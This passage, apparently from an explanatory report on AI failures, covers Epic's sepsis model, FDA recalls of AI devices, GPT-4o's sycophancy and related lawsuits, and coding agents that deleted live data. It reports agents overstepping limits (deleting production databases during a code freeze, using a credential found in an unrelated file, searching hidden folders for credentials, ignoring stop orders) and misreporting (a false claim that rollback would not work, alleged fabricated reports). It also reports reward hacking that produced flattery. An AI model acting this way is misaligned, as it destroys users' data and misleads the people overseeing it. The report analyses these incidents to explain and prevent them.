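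Epic responded that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published evidence that it benefits patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that points to better outcomes with Epic's model. It found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced the alerts. But the researchers compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff who are watching for sepsis record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive.

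Accuracy also differed between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and other serious illnesses were more common. Patients who are already very ill have abnormal readings for many reasons, which makes it harder to identify those developing sepsis. In a later test at four health systems, the AUC of the first version ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own figures could therefore have been roughly right for some hospitals and badly wrong for others.

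Hospitals could have discovered this by testing the model on their own patients, but many adopt such tools without doing so. The model was also in wide use before outside researchers published an adequate evaluation. For about three years, nobody publicly combined Epic's knowledge of how it had built the model with a hospital's knowledge of its own patients.

The researchers measured how accurately the model predicted sepsis and did not count the patients it harmed. Doctors often acted without an alert, so a missed alert did not always mean missed treatment. The hazard was that staff might rely on a system that rarely alerted them to cases they didn't already know about, or lose time to its false alarms.

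### The revised model

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, a few months before the critical study appeared, and released it in 2022. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, a spokesperson said that the company had adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that did not exist when Epic developed the first model. But experts published Sepsis-3 in 2016, two years before the first model's release. When researchers apply the definition to hospital records, they count a patient as having sepsis if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics for a suspected infection and the patient's organs began to fail around the same time.

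The new version combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested retrained versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The new model was better than the old one at every site. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often ordered for suspected sepsis), the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

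Dutta and colleagues reached a similar result at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They ran a locally trained version on 198,494 encounters without showing staff the scores, so the alerts could not influence what doctors did. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and it did not fall when they excluded scores from after doctors had ordered antibiotics or blood cultures. It fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test. The worst leakage seems to be gone, but the model may still benefit from doctors' suspicions of sepsis.

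The definition of sepsis affects the results. Among the same patients, Dutta and colleagues found 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3 but only 2,366 under the definition the government uses to judge hospitals' sepsis care. Sepsis-3 requires cultures and antibiotics, so it leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody suspected. A model could miss all of these patients without lowering its measured sensitivity, even though they most need a warning.

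False alarms remain common too, because sepsis is rare. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues set the threshold so that the new model caught 60% of cases, and it wrongly flagged 17% of the other patients. Of every 1,000 stays in the analysis, 41 involved sepsis, so the model caught about 25 cases and raised about 163 false alarms. Only 13% of its alerts were correct, although its AUC was 0.82. Across the four systems, that share ranged from 13% to 26%. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so one hospital cannot safely copy another's setting.

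Even these figures may overstate the model's accuracy. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an untuned version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. With one score per stay, as is usual, the AUC was 0.86. They then checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a doctor who receives an alert wants to know. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The second test is strict, because an alert ten hours before the onset of sepsis counts as false even if a doctor could have used it. Tuning would probably have improved the results. Still, a hospital that looks only at the AUC of 0.86 will underestimate how often false alerts interrupt its staff.

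Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the improved second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Other medical AI products have also reached patients with little clinical testing. Most AI-enabled devices in the United States enter the market through the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 510(k) clearance, which does not require a prospective test on people. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recalls, affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. Companies began 79 of the recalls (43%) within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for all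 510(k) devices.

Many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, not even on past patients' data. This was true of 40% of those from private companies, 78% of those from established public companies and 97% of those from smaller public companies. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period, Lee and colleagues found that devices without validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled.

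The link may be weaker than that figure suggests. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other characteristics, the paper estimated a typical device's risk of recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with large uncertainty around both estimates. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a fault, which is more likely with a widely sold device. Lee and colleagues could not include software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, so their count would miss a company that replaced a weak model with a better one in an ordinary update.

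## ChatGPT's GPT-4o as a confidant

Unlike Epic's sepsis model, which was sold for a single purpose, OpenAI's ChatGPT is offered for almost any use. In the spring of 2025 its main model was GPT-4o, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update that April made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew it within days. By then many people were confiding in ChatGPT about their private lives, and some were in serious distress. OpenAI had not made this kind of use a primary focus of its safety work.

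### How training for approval produces flattery

An AI model is sycophantic if it gives people answers they will approve of instead of truthful or useful ones. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes such a model as exploiting the quirks of the people who evaluate it, so that its answers look better without being better. For example, a sycophantic model praises a user's plan to put all their savings into a doubtful business instead of asking about costs.

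The cause lies in how developers train chatbots, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of good responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt and reward signals rate them. Training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover several qualities, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

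In the simplest case, the total reward for a response y is a weighted sum,

R(y) = w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + …,

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is that signal's weight. Suppose there are only two signals, one for quality and one for users' approval. A frank reply to the user with the business plan scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 0.2 and quality 0.8, the frank reply wins by 0.74 to 0.50. If approval has a weight of 0.6 and quality 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.62. The numbers are invented, but they show how a change in the weights can teach a model to flatter although nobody asked for flattery. Researchers call this reward hacking: the model scores well on the measured goal by a route its designers did not intend.

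The argument assumes that people like being flattered, and experiments support this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people on conflicts with others. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more. These answers also made them more certain that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

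### The April 2025 update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For the April update, its engineers combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when they tested it individually. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

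In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it does so generally. A shorter explanation, published a few days earlier, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The two accounts are consistent, but neither gives the weights or reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. As with Waymo's school-bus update, the problem seems to have come from a combination of changes that were each reasonable.

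Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts covering areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users with the new model seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in model behaviour also talked to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

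OpenAI's staff had already been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. Yet no test in the release process measured it. The tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with users who wanted help to do harm. Others covered high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health, but a model can answer those well and still praise a reckless plan.

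The company therefore had to choose between good figures and a few experts' unease, and it went with the figures, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to win, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well in it because it flattered. Preferring measurements to hunches is usually sensible, but here the experts' impressions, though vague, were the only evidence that did not depend on whether users were pleased.

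OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The company had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem clearly in user feedback and internal data. That night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

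OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when it could not measure them exactly. But withdrawing the update did not make GPT-4o safe for every user. The company later acknowledged that the model had in rare instances failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

### Personal advice and people in crisis

In its account of the update, OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was "fully recognizing how people have started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice". It had seen much less of this a year earlier. OpenAI had anticipated some of this use, since it had trained its models from early 2023 to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to respond with empathy, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). But it had prepared much more for messages from people in crisis than for someone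 who talks to the chatbot every day for months and comes to rely on its opinion.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* gave the first estimates of the share of users who show signs of such trouble in a given week. The Decoder converted these shares into numbers of people by assuming about 800 million weekly users.

| Possible signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
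|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding their numbers would count some people more than once. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If each group's share of users had stayed the same, its number would have been about an eighth higher.

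Rare conditions are hard to count because even a few false positives per thousand people can distort the estimate. If 1,500 of every million users showed signs of suicidal planning, and OpenAI's software detected 80% of them but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, it would flag 1,200 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The estimate would then be 0.22% instead of 0.15%. These error rates are invented because OpenAI did not publish its own, but it did warn that small differences in method can change the results a great deal.

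The estimates show how many vulnerable people are exposed to the model's faults, but they do not measure the harm ChatGPT has done. Many of these people would have been unwell without it, and some may have received good advice. The estimates also help explain why the April trial was a poor test. Among 10,000 users, one would expect about seven to show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, too few to affect an average rating noticeably.

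### Why long conversations are more dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI said that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation grows. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it may give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The separate software that blocks dangerous content also sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were.

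Long conversations would produce more failures even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply has a chance p of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n replies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in 1,000, that probability is about 1% for ten replies and 63% for 1,000. OpenAI's admission is more worrying than this calculation because it implies that p rises as the conversation goes on. The company did not explain why. One plausible reason is that a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it had already agreed with a user's false belief twenty times, it would be more likely to agree again.

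OpenAI also gave an example that does not involve suicide, in which a user who hasn't slept for two nights says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could subtly reinforce the belief by responding with curiosity. Curiosity about a user's ideas is good in most conversations, so this failure is difficult to find with tests that do not include people who are unwell.

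### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI. The complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, alleges that ChatGPT presented itself as the only confidant who understood him, and calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Raine's messages, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

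In its court response that November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that Raine had described suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it. Both sides' counts could be correct, because a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still write something harmful in other messages. The counts alone are therefore not enough to determine what effect the conversations had. That also requires the full record and Raine's history, which a court has yet to weigh.

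More families and users have sued since. In February 2026 a California court combined twelve cases into one proceeding in San Francisco. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs, attributes the coordinated cases to GPT-4o in its *Case Update*. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a later suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot deepened his delusions.

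By December 2026 the proceeding included 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. He began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and later discussed philosophy and faith with it. His family alleges that the chatbot acted as a mentor, romanticised death, and did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

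A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so that rule would not apply. The families argue that OpenAI's design decisions put emotional intimacy before safety, and that these decisions are defects. OpenAI's legal responsibility was still undecided at the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

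A federal court is hearing a related case about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 a judge refused to halt that suit in favour of similar ones in state court (Daily Journal, 2026). The judge ruled only on which court should proceed, not on whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI described its products as safe when they were harmful. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company wanted to make users dependent. OpenAI had written in August 2025 that its goal was not to hold people's attention. The account of the April update supports a less deliberate explanation, in which engineers rewarded approval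 and this led to flattery. That would not necessarily excuse the company, since its staff had already discussed the risk.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI made a newer model, GPT-5, the default in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected. Some said that GPT-5 was colder, and others said that they had lost a friend or a source of support. Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite renewed protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had so many users that this could still have been hundreds of thousands of people.

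The protests do not show whether GPT-4o was good or bad for the people who wanted to keep it. People can be attached to something that harms them, but someone who found daily comfort in the model had a real interest in keeping it, and removing it suddenly could also cause distress. OpenAI could restore the earlier model in April 2025 without much objection because users had known the faulty version for only a few days. Once people had used GPT-4o for more than a year, withdrawing it was a hazard the company needed to plan for.

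### Measurements of newer models

OpenAI's August 2025 safety report on GPT-5 included a test for sycophancy, which the company had lacked in April. GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 and the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is less sycophantic). Early measurements in real conversations suggested that sycophancy had become 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

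That October, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5 that focused on mental health. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations for the company and compared the updated GPT-5 with earlier models. Software also graded GPT-5's responses before and after the update, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each topic. A response passed if it complied with the company's written description of good behaviour.

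| Topic | Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Software's pass rate for the previous GPT-5 | Software's pass rate for the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the software did. In the software's grading of responses to severe symptoms, the pass rate rose from 27% to 92%, so the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost nine-tenths. The clinicians saw a drop of about four-tenths, although they were comparing the new model with the older GPT-4o. The two methods used different standards, so these figures are not directly comparable. Still, OpenAI trained the model towards the same written description that the software used for grading, and a model can learn to meet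 such a description without satisfying a psychiatrist to the same degree. The clinicians also disagreed among themselves, reaching the same verdict on a response only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to make its models fail, so a pass rate of 92% does not show how often they respond well to people with psychosis in ordinary use. The company estimated that undesired responses in real conversations had fallen by 65% for both severe symptoms and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It did not give the rates before or after, so outsiders cannot work out how many such responses remain. In a new set of difficult long conversations, its latest models remained more than 95% reliable.

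Researchers outside OpenAI found the same problem in other companies' models in 2025. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested how eight models respond to delusions, using 16 prewritten conversations in which a simulated user's false beliefs grow over 12 messages. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means the model reinforced the delusion, the average score was 0.91. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested that the user seek help. The models did worse when the user only hinted at a dangerous plan, which is how many real people would raise it. Simulated users cannot show how often real people become ill, but they let researchers test every model on the same conversation.

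In February 2026 OpenAI said it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In May it reported on safety summaries, a feature meant to help ChatGPT take account of earlier signs of danger. With GPT-5.5 Instant, a newer model, safe responses rose by 39% in tests on suicide and self-harm and by 52% in tests on harm to others. In everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. The feature therefore did not seem to make everyday chats worse for users, but the company could not have learned from user ratings which version was safer.

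OpenAI still calls risk that becomes clear only over time a difficult, long-term challenge. The Habib family's complaint concerns conversations in March and April 2026, after the company had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT and made most of these improvements. If the complaint is accurate, a newer model also failed a vulnerable user in a long exchange that began harmlessly.

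## Coding agents that deleted live data

A chatbot such as GPT-4o affects the world mainly through the people who read its answers, but a program runs a coding agent's text as commands, some of them irreversible. In July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted live business databases without being asked to delete anything. In both cases, customers were using the agents to build and maintain software, as the sellers intended.

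### How a coding agent acts on a computer

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that connects the model to a computer. Suppose a user asks the agent to find out why a web shop's checkout page fails. The program sends the request to the model, together with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model outputs a command, perhaps one that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command and sends the result back to the model, which generates the next command. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the user stops the agent.

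The model can open or delete files only through the program, which runs with the permissions of the user who started it, so the computer treats the agent's commands like the user's own. Some programs ask the user to approve risky commands. They may also run commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. Users can often switch these protections off, and many do, because approving hundreds of commands is tedious.

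In its system card (a safety report) for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI warned that a harmless-sounding request like "clean the folder" can mask destructive operations such as `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

Four terms recur in the cases below. A production database holds the live data that a business and its customers rely on. Developers try out changes in a separate development or staging environment. A credential is a secret, such as a password or an access token, that lets whoever holds it use a service. A backup is a copy from which a business can restore lost data. A code freeze is a period when nobody is supposed to change the software.

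### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit runs a platform on which people build software by describing what they want. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, used it to build a web app. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts that he spent nine days instructing Replit's agent to build the front end for a database of business contacts, then told it to freeze the code.

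The agent deleted the live database during the freeze. According to Fortune (2025), this wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" after database queries came back empty and had run commands without permission. Its instructions prohibited this. Besides the freeze, Lemkin had told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", SFist (2025) reports.

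The agent was working in development, but its permissions let it change the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and Lemkin had already seen such instructions fail. He described returning to Replit that day "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes", in a post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*.

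Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had said that a rollback to an earlier version would not work. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback feature as covering database changes. The agent's false statement was itself a hazard, because a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed. Lemkin also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data to hide what had happened.

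The agent's claim that it panicked is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation, which may not describe the process that produced the action. The sequence of commands and the agent's permissions are better evidence because engineers can check them.

After the incident, Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation matters most because it protects live data even if the agent ignores another code freeze.

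### PocketOS and the token for domain names

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion of PocketOS's production database to 24 April 2026. The company was using Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that two credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The deletion required a token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove internet domain names. The agent used it to send Railway a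 single deletion request, which erased the production database in nine seconds.

Some later reports describe the credential differently. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) calls it a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Crane's account and Railway's own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), agree that it was a Railway token and that Railway hosted the database.

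When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It also quoted rules it had broken, including one against guessing and one against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked. Crane says these rules match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own project rules, so this part of the agent's answer is more reliable than its account of its motives. Git tracks changes to code, so the second rule, read literally, did not mention disks at a hosting company. Rule writers can't list every dangerous command in advance.

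Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been narrower. Crane writes that every Railway token gives full control and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project or environment, but that this token covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with "more access than the work required". Both may be right, because the narrower tokens Railway lists mainly restrict where a token can be used, not what it can do there. A production environment token created to manage domain names might still have been able to delete that environment's disks.

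Railway's dashboard delayed the deletion of a volume by 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but the older interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. The same request removed the volume's backups from view, and the most recent backup Crane could still find was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy and spent the next day helping its customers, the rental companies, reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, people were arriving to pick up cars, and the companies had no record of their bookings.

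Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters such as a fire in a data centre, and it later recovered the whole database. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Crane and Railway confirmed the recovery. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion and to the backups.

This kind of recovery does not work for every deletion. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased the contents of a database asked for the same recovery and was told that the two situations were very different. Railway keeps a snapshot when a whole disk is deleted, as the agent had done at PocketOS, but this customer had deleted data inside a disk that still existed.

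### An inbox and a home directory

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, told the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. It started deleting emails and kept going despite repeated orders to stop, until Yue ran to the computer and shut it down. Yue, quoted in Willison (2026), said the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to fit the model's limits, and that the agent lost the instruction to wait as a result.

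The best-documented case since then involves OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the model deleted most of the files in the home directory of AI investor Matt Shumer's Mac during a cleanup task on 10 July 2026. OpenAI investigated a handful of such reports. In a statement Willison reproduces, its engineering lead said the model most often tried to change `$HOME`, the variable that points to the user's home directory, to a temporary directory, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

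### Four failures in sequence

Several things went wrong in each of the two database cases, and different people could have prevented each of them.

| Contributing failure | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference by the model | It responded to empty query results with commands that nobody had approved | It assumed that the deletion would affect only staging |
| Instruction treated as a barrier | The code freeze was a message to the agent | Written rules told the agent not to guess or destroy data |
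| Excessive permissions | An agent in development could change production data | A token for domain names could delete disks |
| Backups within reach of the same credential | No evidence of this, since a rollback worked | The deletion also removed the backups that the customer could see |

An instruction makes a destructive command less likely, while a barrier blocks the command whatever the model writes. An instruction can fail without any misunderstanding. In the case of Yue's inbox, the model could not follow the instruction because the software had removed it. A token that only permits edits to domain names would be a barrier, because Railway would reject a deletion request that used it.

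The chance that one task ends in permanent loss is

P(loss) = P(D) · P(L | D) · P(B | D, L),

where D means that the agent issues a destructive command nobody wanted, L that its permissions let the command reach live data, and B that no usable backup survives. Suppose that agents carry out a million tasks and issue such a command in one of every 10,000. That makes 100 commands. If one in ten reaches live data and one in five of those deletions leaves no backup, two businesses lose their data for good. If the same credential also controls every backup, the last probability rises to nearly 1 and ten businesses lose their data. These numbers are invented, but they show why the location of a backup can matter as much as the quality of the model. Better instructions reduce only P(D), whereas a strict limit on permissions can bring P(L | D) close to zero.

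### Who was at fault

Many programmers saw the PocketOS deletion as an ordinary engineering error. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) quotes in its title the view that the founder was entirely to blame. PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read, and it had no recent backup outside Railway. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that the company had not kept the agent strictly in a test environment. A faulty script or a tired employee with the same token could have done the same damage, and engineers have known for decades how to prevent such accidents.

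Vaughan (2026) writes in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that every reported deletion by GPT-5.6 happened in full-access mode without a sandbox. Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, lost a production database when the model cleaned up after a test. The project's address for its test database pointed to the live one, so almost any automated test could have caused the loss.

But the products arguably invited such use. Replit's customers describe what they want in plain language and may not know what a production database is. Replit also supplied both the agent and the database it deleted, so if giving the agent too much access was a deployer's error, much of that error was Replit's. In documentation that Crane quotes, Cursor promised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from destroying production environments. The day before the deletion, Railway had advertised a way to connect AI agents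 to its service. A company that sells an agent for unattended work should expect some customers to leave credentials on the same computer, which is reasonably foreseeable human behaviour in the language of the EU's AI Act.

The comparison with a faulty script is also limited, because a programmer can read a script before running it, and the script will do only what it contains. The agent at PocketOS found its own way to delete a disk, by searching unrelated files for a token, and nobody at the company had written down that plan. To prevent this, the company would have had to secure every credential the agent could reach, not only the ones the task needed.

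The engineering argument explains why the damage was so large better than it explains why an agent with a staging task deleted anything at all. A contractor who found a key in an unrelated drawer and used it to empty a storeroom would still be to blame, even if the owner should have locked the drawer. The companies' later changes also count against blaming the customer alone. Replit and Railway both added protection that their customers could not have built into the platforms, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI said GPT-5.6 should not delete users' files even in full-access mode.

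Complete isolation would probably have prevented most of these losses. In September 2026 a user of Anthropic's agent Claude Code reportedly let it repair copies of a project that were meant to be isolated. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* records that the agent followed links from the copies into the live project and deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, along with the project's version history. This account rests on the user's word. A hazard analysis, which looks on paper for ways a system could cause harm, could have identified such links, or the PocketOS token, before anyone started an agent.

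### How often agents take destructive actions

Nobody has published a reliable rate of destructive actions by agents in ordinary use. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but it doesn't give a rate. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the evaluation group METR, relies mostly on public reports, so it may omit much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

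Developers test for this behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks in which the company placed changes and data belonging to the user. It scored whether the model left these intact and whether it also completed the task.

| Model | Avoided destroying data | Avoided it and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
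| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If the scores are read as shares of tasks, Sol destroyed data in 17% of them and GPT-5.5 in 12%. The second column is necessary because a model that did nothing would get a perfect score in the first. As in its mental health tests, OpenAI chose cases that were likely to make the models fail, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Even those comparisons require some caution, because OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful and trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them.

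In a second measurement, closer to real work, OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and used software to rate how serious any misbehaviour was. Sol took actions at the second-highest severity level more often than GPT-5.5. This level covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI called the absolute rates low and warned that they do not directly measure the danger to customers, who use the model differently.

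The incidents inside OpenAI resemble the public ones. A user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). When Sol could not find them, it chose three others without asking and deleted work on them, some of which may have been lost. In another case, Sol searched hidden folders for credentials and copied them to a different machine to restart a job, much as the agent at PocketOS had searched for a token. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and a tendency to treat any action as allowed unless it is clearly forbidden. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence is part of the cause, although persistence also makes an agent useful on long tasks.

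OpenAI published these findings on 9 July 2026 and advised users to supervise the model's coding work. Shumer lost the files the next day. OpenAI knew that the model sometimes deleted things it shouldn't, but a general warning gave users little to act on. A week later, its engineers described the failure much more precisely. It involved full access, no sandbox, and a temporary directory defined through `$HOME`, and a tester could have reproduced it on a spare computer. By August, OpenAI had changed its coding tool so that a deletion command checks its target before it runs, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

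## The OpenAI test that harmed Hugging Face

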